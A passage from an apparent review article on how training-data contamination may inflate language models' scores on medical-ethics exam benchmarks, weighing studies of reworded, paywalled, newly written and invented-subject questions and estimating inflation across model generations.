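The results for different years suggest that the real figure may be even lower. Llama 3.3 70B, which Bedi and colleagues had already tested by April 2025, can't have trained on an exam from 2026. Yet its contamination range on the quiz was 13.5 to 18% for the 2026 questions, compared with 17.5 to 18% for those from 2015. Unless the 2026 exam reused older questions, most of these positive results must be false. The earlier quiz of Polish specialist exams lacked this kind of control.

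The study also shows that factors other than memory can easily change a score. An earlier version of the benchmark included a sample answer in its instructions, and many models tended to copy it. When Lasik and colleagues removed the sample and, where they could, restricted the output to valid answers, Meditron3-70B's average score on the same exam questions rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. That difference is about as large as the effect of the altered formats on the worst-affected models.

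Altered questions can also raise the scores of models that tend to choose a "none of the above" option. MediPhi-Instruct, a small medical model, was the only one to score higher on the altered Polish questions than on the originals, because it tended to choose "None of the answers is correct". The 68 questions in the study by Bedi and colleagues have the same weakness, since "None of the other answers" was always the correct answer. A model that chose it every time, without reading the questions, would have scored 100%.

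Another possible cause is cue-reading, where a model uses hints in the options to find the answer. Lasik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given only the options beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons. Replacing the correct option removes any hints it contained, so a model that relied on them will do worse even if it had never seen the question. Ethics questions may be especially easy to answer this way, because options that begin with talking to the patient are often correct and options that ignore the patient's concerns rarely are.

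Removing the answer options has a similar effect. In *From Small to Large*, it lowered accuracy whether or not the models could rebuild the questions. Several studies in *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, a review of AI in the training of ear, nose and throat specialists, also found large differences between question formats. We should therefore expect accuracy to fall after a change of format in most models, contaminated or not.

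To isolate memorisation, a tester would have to make the same change to questions that the model can't have seen. The part of the fall due to memorisation is then roughly

M = F_exposed − F_new,

where F_exposed is the fall on questions that were probably in the training data and F_new is the fall on comparable new ones. Suppose that replacing the right answer lowers a model's score by 30 points on questions from a public bank and by 24 points on newly written questions. Only about 6 points would then be a sign of memorisation. The calculation works only if the two sets are about equally difficult and the model does similarly well on them before the change, once any advantage from memorisation is set aside. None of the studies of medical questions above reports a comparison of this kind.

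### Does the answer key still hold?

All of these tests depend on the tester knowing the right answer to the altered question. Bedi and colleagues' clinician could confirm the new answer for only 68 of 100 questions, presumably because another option was still defensible in many of the rest. The proportion could easily be lower in ethics, where the wrong options are often reasonable steps taken at the wrong time, such as asking a court about the bleeding girl.

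In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024) reported only 55.9% agreement among physicians on ethics questions. If experts disagree that often about ordinary questions, one reviewer's approval is weak evidence that an altered answer key is correct, and some model answers marked wrong will be ones that another physician would have given.

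Even a careful rewording can change something that matters morally. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people check 100 of their edited posts, and both found the central conflict intact in every one. But an edit that preserves the conflict can still change the reader's evidence about the people in it. A narrator who describes her own behaviour may seem less reliable than an outside observer, so a model that changes its verdict when the point of view changes isn't necessarily making a mistake.

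In the transfusion case, changing a few words could change the answer. If "She will die within the hour without a transfusion" becomes "She could die without a transfusion", the sentence sounds much the same, but the physician may now have time to call a judge. Option C becomes a reasonable answer, and a model that switches to it is responding appropriately to the new wording. A scorer still using B as the key would record a fall in accuracy and might attribute it to memorisation. To catch this, the experts would need to answer the reworded question themselves before seeing the old key.

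## How do models do on ethics questions they are unlikely to have seen?

If exposure has raised a model's score on public ethics questions, the model should do worse on comparable questions it has never seen. Such questions are hard to find. Researchers have tried paid question banks, newly written cases and, in general medicine, questions about an organ that doesn't exist.

| Material | Why a model may not have seen it | How it could still be in the training data | Guarantee |
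|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from a paid bank | A login keeps out most scrapers | Copies on flashcard sites, study appendices, users' chats | Weak |
| New questions based on public rules | The wording is new | The rules that supply the answers are public | Strong for the question, weak for the answer |
| New cases modelled on published ones | The wording and circumstances are new | The source case and its commentary | Strong for the wording, weak for the source |
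| New cases from private records | Neither the case nor its source was public | A leak of the records or the test | Strong |
| Questions about an invented subject | Nobody had written about the subject | A leak of the test | Strong |

Even the strong guarantees cover only models trained before the test became public.

### Free questions and a paid bank

In the most direct comparison on ethics questions, from 2023, Brin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 80 questions about ethics, communication and professionalism. Of these, 21 were public and 59 came from AMBOSS.

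| | Public USMLE samples | AMBOSS | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14 of 21 (66.7%) | 36 of 59 (61.0%) | 5.7 |
| GPT-4 | 21 of 21 (100%) | 51 of 59 (86.4%) | 13.6 |
| AMBOSS users | No figure | 78% | |

GPT-4 made all eight of its mistakes on the paywalled AMBOSS questions, which is the pattern contamination would produce. But if eight mistakes fell at random among the 80 questions, all of them would fall in the AMBOSS set about 7.6% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which also counts equally unlikely results in the other direction, gives a two-sided p of about 0.10.

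The improvement between the two models is even less conclusive. GPT-4 gained 33.3 points over GPT-3.5 on the public questions and 25.4 on AMBOSS, a difference of 7.9 points. Treating the four scores as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.667 × 0.333/21 + 0 + 0.610 × 0.390/59 + 0.864 × 0.136/59) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 points. The scores aren't really independent, because both models answered the same questions, but allowing for any possible overlap in their mistakes only moves the figure between about 12 and 14. An approximate 95% range for the difference runs from −17 to +33 points. The data are therefore compatible with a large effect of exposure, with none, and with a greater gain on the paywalled questions.

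GPT-4 corrected all seven of GPT-3.5's mistakes on the public questions, so those questions couldn't have shown a larger advantage. On the other hand, the AMBOSS questions may be harder. AMBOSS users scored 78%, but there is no comparable figure for the public questions, so we can't tell which set people find harder.

The public questions may not have been in the training data either. The USMLE website released them between June 2022 and March 2023, but OpenAI said most of GPT-4's pretraining data ended in September 2021. GPT-4 could still have been trained on them through later data, or through older sample tests if the website reused some questions.

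Comparisons on general medical questions show a wider gap, but they have the same difficulty problem. In *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, ChatGPT got 115 of 189 free official questions right (61%) and 86 of 200 AMBOSS questions (43%). That gap is too large to be chance, but the choice of questions within AMBOSS seems to matter nearly as much. GPT-3.5 scored 46% on 900 AMBOSS questions in *Advancements in AI Medical Education*, and ChatGPT scored 58% on 3,000 in *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT's Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions*. Model updates may explain part of the spread in AMBOSS scores, but the paywall can't explain any of it, because all the AMBOSS questions were behind it.

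The paywall is also a rather weak barrier. Questions could leak through the appendix that Brin and colleagues published. They could also leak through users' chats, as *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?* acknowledges for its own AMBOSS questions. AMBOSS updates its bank continuously, so some questions may be newer than a model's training data, but a tester would need each question's date to identify them.

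Danehy, Hecht and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Performs Worse on USMLE-Style Ethics Questions Compared to Medical Knowledge Questions*, took all their questions from AMBOSS, so the ethics and knowledge questions came from the same source. They matched 27 ethics questions with 27 knowledge questions of similar difficulty for medical students and ran them 30 times on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 18 points lower on ethics than on knowledge. GPT-3.5 scored 7 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 22 points on ethics and 33 on knowledge.

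Repeating the questions 30 times makes the score on each one more precise, but with only 27 ethics questions, the 18-point gap between knowledge and ethics scores amounts to about five questions. The gap means GPT-4 scored at most about 82% on ethics, so it can't have memorised the whole question bank and its answer key. Exposure to the bank should also have helped about equally with both kinds of question. More likely, the gap arose because models learn the answers to knowledge questions more reliably from general medical text.

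*Assessing the performance of ChatGPT in medical ethical decision-making* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger set of 273 questions on ethics, communication and health policy. All of them came from paid question banks, so the study has no public questions to compare them with.

### New cases with no right answer

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 50 new ethical dilemmas to 12 models and 25 US physicians. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want to continue life support, but some clinicians consider it disproportionate. The physician has to choose between continuing intensive care and switching to comfort care, and hospital policy and the law allow either.

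GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models tested, drafted each test case from a patient case in a biomedical publication. Its instructions were to keep the type of conflict but change the circumstances and avoid recognisable phrasing. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited 24 of the 50 they kept. The exact wording should have been new to the models, but the source cases may have been in their training data.

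Agreement is the share of the test's 50 cases on which two decision-makers chose the same option. A model's choice on each case is the option it picked most often over ten runs. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because the test has no answer key.

| Pairs compared | Range of agreement |
|---|---|
| Two models | 60–92% |
| Two physicians | 38–82% |
| A model and a physician | 28–76% |

With two options, random choices would agree about half the time. The physicians were often divided, splitting 18 to 7 in the median case, so a model that always sided with the majority would agree with a typical physician on only about three quarters of the cases. Chandak and colleagues deliberately looked for cases without a widely accepted answer, so it would be a mistake to attribute the difference between these figures and GPT-4's 86% on AMBOSS to contamination.

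They also estimated how much weight each decision-maker gave to four values: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. For each value, an option scored +1 if it promoted the value, −1 if it violated it and 0 otherwise. If Δ is the first option's score minus the second's, and p is the probability of choosing the first option, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J.

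The weights w are then converted into shares that add up to 100%. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 44%, while GPT-5.2 gave it 6%. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of individual physicians, and the other four all gave autonomy much less weight than the physicians. GPT-5.2 was the furthest from the physicians, so working on the drafts didn't bring it closer to them. The exact shares depend somewhat on who scores the options. When other physicians rescored the options, the highest-ranked value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models.

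The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82% of these cases, including many that divided the physicians, so consistent answers are poor evidence that a model has memorised an answer key. In an earlier study, Brin and colleagues found something similar when they asked models, "Are you sure?" GPT-4 kept all 80 of its answers, including the eight wrong ones, while GPT-3.5 changed 40 of its 50 correct answers.

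Chandak and colleagues also reworded the sentences describing the values at stake and tested three recent models on the new versions. On average, fewer than 9% of answers differed from a model's usual choice, compared with 3% when the team repeated the original text. This gives a rough idea of how much rewording matters when a model hasn't seen the case. If a similarly strong model changed its answer on 25% of reworded questions from a public bank, ordinary sensitivity to wording would be a less convincing explanation. But rewording may affect models' answers differently on questions that divide experts than on exam questions.

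Reversing a value, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23% of the answers. The rest may have stayed the same only because other considerations outweighed the patient's preference, though in a famous case an unchanged answer might look like recall.

In July 2026 the team ran the cases on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its usual choice differed from GPT-5.2's on six of the 50 cases, and its value weights were a little closer to the physicians'. The cases have no answer key, so nobody can say whether the six changes were improvements, but memorising a key can't have caused them.

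### Private notes, public rules and a casebook

Models are less likely to have seen private records, but these may yield very few cases. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of how models respond to patients' preferences, began with 98,759 de-identified notes by health workers and pharmacists. An automated search found 69 notes in which preferences seemed to matter, and these yielded 22 vignettes. The first experiment used two of the vignettes in its first phase and one in its second. With so few cases, a model's result could depend heavily on the details of one patient.

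Public rules allow a much larger test. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) built 986 questions from 168 articles of Chinese regulations on reproductive ethics. The questions were new, but models could have trained on the regulations. Even so, all eight models did poorly at citing the rules that supported their answers, so making a text public does not guarantee that a model can recall it when needed.

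*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) takes a third approach, using cases generated by a model. Human reviewers found the cases clinically plausible, but clinical ethicists haven't yet answered them, so the results describe the models' preferences without showing whether those preferences are sound.

*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, 2025) describes a study at the Mayo Clinic that used 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. Some were new cases based on clinical experience, and others were based on a 2016 casebook, *100 Cases in Clinical Ethics and Law*. The paper doesn't give the number from each source. ChatGPT-4o agreed with the majority of a five-physician panel on 27 cases, Llama 3.1 on 26 and Gemini 1.5 on 22. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.32, 0.14 and 0, respectively.

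These low figures don't rule out exposure to the casebook. The standard was the panel's opinion, so memorizing the book's discussion would help a model only where the physicians agreed with it.

Mugu's team then revised the prompts until they could no longer reduce the number of disagreements, and agreement rose to between 38 and 40 of the 44 cases. Since they tested the new prompts on the same cases, the improvement may not carry over to others. In one case, a teacher brings in a nine-year-old girl with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Gemini answered yes when the question was whether the surgeon could proceed, but no when the question was whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". The revised wording points directly to the problem, and a hint like this can inflate a score much as contamination can.

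### An organ that doesn't exist

A correct answer to a multiple-choice question may not show knowledge, even when the question is certainly new. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* with questions about the anatomy and diseases of the Glianorex, an organ that they made up and that no model could have learned about. None of the questions were about ethics.

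A physician wrote a short description of the organ, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded it into a textbook of about 35,000 words. The same two models then wrote 488 four-option questions from the textbooks and translated them into French. The tested models averaged 63.8% without seeing the textbooks, while two physicians who tried 100 of the questions each got 27%, about what random guessing would give.

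To find out how this was possible, the team gave DeepSeek-V3 the answer options without the questions. It still chose correctly 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when it saw the questions too. Its written reasoning included choosing specific answers over vague ones, looking for the option that sounded most like a correct exam answer, and treating the imaginary diseases as if they worked like real ones. The team found no sign that it chose options by length.

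The 63.8% figure may overstate how well models do on questions written by people. Language models wrote these questions and may have left stylistic clues that other models pick up more easily than physicians do. This makes the result more relevant to PrinciplismQA and PsychEthicsBench, because models also wrote most of their multiple-choice questions.

A simple calculation shows how much test-taking skill could matter. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and gets a share g of the others right by other means. Its score is then

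s = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (s − g) / (1 − g).

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the AMBOSS ethics questions. If it guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer (g = 25%), it knew 82% of the answers. If it was as good at working out ethics answers as the average model was with the Glianorex questions, it knew only 62%. Nobody has measured g for the AMBOSS ethics questions, and it could be higher or lower than for the Glianorex. But the gap between the two estimates shows why a good score on unseen questions, though it rules out memorised answers, doesn't establish that the model understands the ethics.

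An ethics version of this control would need made-up rules, such as the consent law of an imaginary country. It would show how well models can guess the expected answer, but not whether they know the real norms.

### When the answer key may be wrong

Seven models did worse on average than random guessing on the new ethics questions in *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a test of heart care. Sixteen cardiology physicians prepared the test from a Shanghai hospital's records and examination data, and two senior colleagues checked it. It includes 215 ethics questions with five options each, so random guessing would get 20%. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 17.34%, with scores from 15.35% to 20.47%.

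It is hard to believe that this result shows contamination, with models doing well on familiar ethics questions and very badly on new ones. Models scored almost 64% on questions about an organ that doesn't exist, so the seven strong models should be able to beat random guessing on ethics questions even without relevant knowledge. The same seven models averaged 62 out of 100 on CardioBench's open-ended questions about communicating with patients.

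A fault in the scoring would explain the result more easily. If a program shuffled the answer options without updating the key, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 20%. Li and colleagues list problems with the key or the order of the options among the possible causes, along with ambiguous options, errors in processing the models' output, difficult scenarios and a failure of reasoning. They had only total scores, so they couldn't tell these causes apart, and they call for a check of every question and its key. Elsewhere they interpret the low scores as a sign that models struggle with ethical reasoning, which seems premature without that check.

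Smaller problems with an answer key can also lower a score. On the UK's Situational Judgement Test, an exam on professional dilemmas for final-year medical students, ChatGPT scored 76% overall but got only 23% of the multiple-choice questions entirely right. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Situational Judgement Test* suggests that some of the errors may be due to the exam itself, because experts often disagree about its correct answers.

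Several cardiologists could check CardioBench's answer key by answering 30 of the ethics questions without seeing it. If they agreed with one another but not with the key, the key would probably be wrong. A faulty key could also help reveal contamination later. A model can't reason its way to answers that are wrong at random, so a future model that scored 80% on the uncorrected questions would almost certainly have trained on the key.

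## How much of the rise in scores between model generations could contamination explain?

Contamination probably inflates scores on general medical questions by a few percentage points, but scores have often risen by much more than that from one model generation to the next. Nobody seems to have measured this inflation on ethics questions, so any estimate for them has to rely on results from other subjects. Contamination could still explain much of a small rise, such as one between two closely related releases.

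### From exposure to points

A model's score inflation depends on how many of the test questions it trained on and how much that helped. If e is the share of questions in its training data, and g is the accuracy it gains from exposure on questions of equal difficulty, then

I = e × g.

The condition about difficulty is needed because widely copied questions may also be easier, and a model would do better on those anyway.

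Contamination can explain a rise between two models only if this product changes:

I_new − I_old = (e_new × g_new) − (e_old × g_old).

Suppose an older model trained on 30% of the questions in a bank and is 20 points more accurate on those questions as a result, which raises its overall score by 6 points. Its successor trained on 60% of the questions but could have answered most of them anyway, so it gains only 10 points on them. This also raises its overall score by 6 points, so contamination explains none of the rise between the two models, even though exposure doubled.

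### An estimate from rebuilt questions

*From Small to Large* tested whether models could rebuild exam questions from their answer options. The two strongest models rebuilt about 26% of the questions, and models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could rebuild. If the two strongest models had trained on exactly the questions they rebuilt, and the whole gap came from that exposure, their scores would be inflated by roughly 26% × 7.4, or 1.9 points. Without the answer options, the gap was 14.5 points, which gives an inflation of roughly 3.8 points.

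This calculation combines the best models' rebuilding rate with the average gap across all twelve models. Each model's own figures give estimates of 0.9 to 1.8 points with the options and 1.3 to 3.8 points without them.

The change in estimated inflation between models is smaller still. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, rebuilt 9.3% of the questions and was 12.9 points more accurate on those, which gives an estimated inflation of 1.2 points. Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model from 2025, rebuilt 17.3% and was 5.1 points more accurate on those, which gives 0.9 points. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 84.5%, while estimated inflation fell slightly. Without the answer options, accuracy rose by 23 points and estimated inflation by 0.7 points.

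These estimates could be too low, because a model may have trained on a question and still be unable to rebuild it. For example, if a model trained on half of a test and gained 10 points on that half, its true inflation is 5 points. If it can rebuild half of the questions it trained on and none of the others, then a third of the questions it can't rebuild are ones it trained on. This raises its average accuracy on the questions it can't rebuild by 3.3 points and shrinks the visible gap to 6.7. Multiplying that gap by the 25% of the test that the model can rebuild gives an estimate of only 1.7 points, a third of the true figure. The inputs in this example are close to the real ones, so the real inflation could also be about three times the estimates.

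These figures could also be too high, because easy questions are easier to rebuild and models seem to have rebuilt most of them without relying on memory. On the same question, models that could rebuild it had only 1.07 times the odds of answering correctly as models that could not, and this difference may be due to chance. Taken at face value, it would raise accuracy from 81% to 82% on the questions a model could rebuild, and by about a quarter of a percentage point over the whole test.

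Qwen 3.7 Plus both rebuilt and correctly answered 25.2% of the questions. On the most extreme assumption, that it would have missed all of these without its memory of them, contamination inflated its score by 25.2 points. But it would probably not have missed them all, because it also correctly answered 88% of the questions it couldn't rebuild.

All of this concerns general medical questions. The same calculation would probably overstate exposure for ethics questions, because their options usually make the correct answer easier to guess.

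### What happens when researchers plant test questions

Researchers can measure the gain from exposure more directly by putting test questions into the training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and scattered questions from seven general benchmarks through the training text. Some questions appeared 4 times and others 12 to 144 times. Another 10,000 questions, with the same mix of benchmarks, never appeared. The benchmarks included MMLU, but none was an ethics test.

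| Model size | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

The larger model gained almost 16 points from four copies, compared with 6 for the smaller one. A single copy usually changed scores by only one or two points, too little for the team to measure reliably.

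These models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla after the model that made it popular. Most recent models train on far more text. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. The additional text makes a model forget test questions it has seen. Twelve copies of a question still raised the smallest model's accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount, but at 15 times the amount, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

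Bordt and colleagues found the same in a larger model, OLMo-7B. They added each benchmark question four times to the training data of partly trained versions, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After they continued ordinary training for 13% of the remaining time, the gain shrank by 87%, to about 2 points.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens of text, about seven times the Chinchilla amount. They spread copies of each question evenly through training. Four copies raised accuracy by about one point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

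Inflation therefore depends heavily on the number of copies, which nobody has counted for ethics questions. If 30% of a question bank appeared in training four times, the last result would imply inflation of 0.3 points, compared with 5.7 points if the same 30% appeared 144 times. Bordt and colleagues also found that models remember questions best when the copies recur throughout training. That seems more likely for a popular bank question, which students keep copying onto new flashcard pages, than for a commentary in an ethics journal.

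The effect of contamination on scores could grow or shrink from one model generation to the next. Newer models tend to be larger, so they memorise more from each copy of a test item, but they also train on more text, so they forget more.

*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that two kinds of post-training increased the lead of contaminated models over clean ones: *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model on worked examples, and *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for good answers. Further pretraining on clean text could make that lead look small, but it returned in post-training. The 2 points left in OLMo-7B might therefore have grown if its developers had then tuned that version.

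*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found a more mixed pattern on a mathematics test. Fine-tuning a model on the test's practice questions made it better at predicting the text of the real questions if it had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test in pretraining. Fine-tuning made no difference at 10 copies and made the predictions worse above 10. The two papers' results differ for tests that appear many times in the pretraining data, perhaps because the first paper measured the gap between contaminated and clean models while the second measured prediction error.

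Exposure can also raise scores on questions that a model hasn't seen. Spiesberger and colleagues tuned the model Qwen3-8B on duplicates of some of a test's questions and compared it with a version tuned on clean data.

| Qwen3-8B tuned on | Questions with duplicates | Rest of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 60.4% | 59.0% |
| Contaminated data | 73.6% | 68.9% |

The contaminated version gained 13.2 points on the duplicated questions and 9.9 on the rest. Anyone who used the rest of the test as an unexposed control would put the gain at only 3.3 points. If h is the gain on the unseen questions, a fuller formula is

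I = (e × g) + ((1 − e) × h).

If half of the test were exposed, this would give 11.6 points of inflation, while the estimate from the control would be 1.7. Fine-tuning is much more concentrated than pretraining, so h is probably smaller for questions scattered through web text. But h could be substantial for a model tuned on a large set of exam questions, and the estimates from rebuilt questions don't account for it.

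### The two halves of MedEthicsQA

Wei and colleagues tested several generations of Meta's Llama models on both halves of MedEthicsQA, the recycled exam questions and the open-ended ones based on research papers.

| Model | Multiple choice (% correct) | Open-ended (% of key points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.3 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.3 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.2 | 32.8 |
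| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4o | 91.1 | 37.0 |

From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B, the multiple-choice score rose by 29 points and the open-ended score by 4. From Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.1 70B, the multiple-choice score rose by 7.1 points and the open-ended score fell by 1.2. Contamination from recycled questions would produce this pattern, because the multiple-choice questions had circulated with their answers, while the open-ended ones were newly written. The finished test came out after these Llama models, so they could have trained on its sources but not on the test itself.

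Contamination can't plausibly explain most of the 29-point rise from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 7B missed 50.7% of the questions. If Llama 3 8B were no better at ethics, it would need to have memorised the answers to 57% of the test (29 / 50.7). This assumes the memorised questions were of average difficulty and the older model had memorised none. The closely related Llama 3.1 8B could rebuild only 9.3% of general medical questions. In the experiment by Bordt and Pawelczyk, 144 copies of every question added just 19 points, although a model of 8 billion parameters might well memorise more.

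The smaller rise is harder to judge. Inflation of 1.9 points would account for about 7% of the 29-point rise but 27% of the 7.1-point one. If the true inflation were three times as high, as it could be when models fail to reproduce many questions they have seen, the shares would be 20% and 80%. Both calculations assume that the older model's score was not inflated, and any inflation in that score would lower these shares.

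No explanation easily accounts for other details of the 70B comparison. Between the same two generations, the 8B model gained only 1.7 points. New exposure could have helped the larger model more because it memorises more, but Llama 3 70B also scored surprisingly low, 2.9 points above the 8B model of its generation. Med42-70B, a medical model tuned from Llama 3 70B, scored 84.6%. Tuning could therefore produce almost half of the 7.1-point gain without a new pretrained model, either because it brought out knowledge the model already had or because the tuning data included similar exam questions.

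Test format also affects scores. When Wei and colleagues put four example questions in the prompt, Llama 2 13B rose from 53.6% to 61.3%, Llama 2 7B fell from 49.3% to 44.6%, and Llama 3 8B hardly changed. The examples reduced Llama 3 8B's lead over Llama 2 13B from 24.7 points to 18, though neither model had trained on anything new. Older models may lose points because they handle the format badly, so a newer model could score higher without knowing more ethics. Removing easy questions also affects these comparisons, by an unknown amount.

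A rise of 4 points in the open-ended scores is larger than it looks, because those scores vary less between models. Across the general models that Wei and colleagues tested, the open-ended scores span 11.4 points and the multiple-choice scores span 41.8. The gain from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B covers 35% of the open-ended range and 69% of the multiple-choice range. Relative to these ranges, the multiple-choice gain is about twice the open-ended gain, compared with about seven times in raw points.

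Tuning also strongly affects the open-ended score. Two medical models built on Llama 3.1 8B, Aloe-8b-beta and Meditron3-8b, had almost the same multiple-choice score, 79.2% and 78.9%. Their open-ended scores were 35.3% and 24.0%, as far apart as those of Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o. That gap could come from how the models write their answers. A flat open-ended score is therefore weak evidence that a new generation is no better at ethics, and it can't show that the rise in multiple-choice scores is false.

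### Reasoning, answer length and exposure

PrinciplismQA, the test by Hong and colleagues, shows the opposite pattern. Its "Knowledge" part contains the multiple-choice textbook questions, and its "Practice" part contains the journal cases, which are scored with checklists.

| Model | Knowledge | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.7 | 70.8 |
| OpenAI o3 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 70.4 | 69.5 |
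| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 70.2 | 72.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without thinking | 70.0 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 70.0 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.5 | 40.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 64.4 | 64.3 |

OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored almost 10 points higher than GPT-4.1 on Practice and slightly lower on Knowledge. Both are OpenAI models from the same period, so any exposure to the journal's old, public commentaries was probably similar, although o3 could have memorized more of them.

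Comparing the same model with and without thinking is a better way to measure the effect of reasoning, because turning thinking on shouldn't change what the model has been exposed to. Thinking added 2.9 points on Practice for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, and nothing on Knowledge for either. These gains are much smaller than the gap between GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning alone may not explain that gap. Some of the gains could also come from recall, since a model that thinks for longer might remember more of a commentary.

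Longer answers could easily explain the gap. The Practice checklists contain 6,555 points for 1,466 questions, or about 4.5 per question, so a lead of 9.9 points on the score amounts to 0.44 of a checklist point per question. If o3 mentioned one more consideration in a typical answer and the grader gave it half credit, that would account for the whole lead. The scoring rules penalise excessive repetition, but not long lists of relevant points. Hong and colleagues don't report the length of the answers, so readers can't check this from the paper.

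Tuning can change a checklist score substantially. MedGemma 27B, the medical version of Gemma 3 27B, scored 24 points higher than the original on Practice and about one point lower on Knowledge. Its medical training might have included some of the journal's cases. But Gemma 3 27B also scored lower on Practice than its own 4B version, which got 42.8, and a larger model is unlikely to be worse at ethics than a much smaller one from the same family. Unusually short or incomplete answers from Gemma 3 27B would be a simpler explanation for its low score, particularly as Hong and colleagues limited the open models to 2,048 tokens.

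### What the rival explanations predict

A rise in scores could also come from better general ability, more ethics text in the training data, or alignment training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to behave honestly and avoid harm. Each of these could raise scores on old public questions, as contamination could, but the expected results differ for reworded and new questions.

| Explanation | Old public questions | Same questions reworded | New questions |
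|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-item exposure | Rise | Smaller rise, if recall depends on wording | Little or no rise |
| Source-case exposure | Rise | Similar rise | Rise only if they reuse a familiar published case |
| Practice with the format | Rise | Similar rise | Rise only in the practised format |
| Better general ability | Rise | Similar rise | Similar rise, and in other subjects too |
| More general ethics text | Rise | Similar rise | Similar rise, mainly in ethics |
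| Alignment training | Rise where the key fits the trained values | Similar rise | Similar rise, mainly in ethics |

None of the ethics studies discussed so far ran two generations of models on all three kinds of question. Brin and colleagues came closest, with public and paywalled questions. GPT-4's gains on the two sets differed by 7.9 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

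Testing models on new questions can't separate the last three explanations, because all three predict higher scores on those questions. Separating them requires comparing ethics with a second subject. In the study by Danehy and colleagues, GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 was smaller on ethics (22 points) than on medical knowledge (33 points). If the improvement had come mainly from ethics text or alignment training, we would expect the larger gain in ethics. Better general ability fits these results more easily, though the study was too small to settle the matter.

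The effect of alignment training is especially hard to isolate. The cleanest comparison would test the same pretrained model before and after alignment training, but Wei and colleagues used chat versions, which had already gone through post-training, and Hong and colleagues also compared finished models.

The Emory University study, *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios*, suggests alignment as a possible reason Claude Sonnet 4 answered 180 of 200 questions correctly and GPT-4o only 140. Anthropic trained Claude with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, some taken from the UN's declaration of human rights. A second model then judges which of several answers fits the principles best. This training plausibly helps with questions about consent or honesty. But the two models also differ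 in their training data and general ability, and the Emory group says it can't isolate the cause.

The result also doesn't clearly hold on PrinciplismQA, where GPT-4.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on Knowledge and 4.2 points higher on Practice. GPT-4.1 is a different model from GPT-4o, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they make Claude's lead in one study weak evidence for a general benefit from its alignment training.

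### What newer models' scores add

Some general medical tests have been public for years, so they provide another check. *From Small to Large* compares the best results from 2026 with GPT-4's from 2023.

| Test | GPT-4, 2023 | Best model in the 2026 study | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 86.1% | 94.7% | 8.6 |
| MedMCQA | 73.7% | 83.8% | 10.1 |
| PubMedQA | 81.2% | 81.6% | 0.4 |

If new models had simply memorised more public material, their scores on PubMedQA should have risen too, because the test has been public since 2019. Test-takers must answer yes, no or maybe to whether a study's abstract supports a conclusion. Experts can reasonably disagree about when a cautious finding counts as "maybe", so a model that reasons well will still miss some questions that a model with a memorised answer key would get right.

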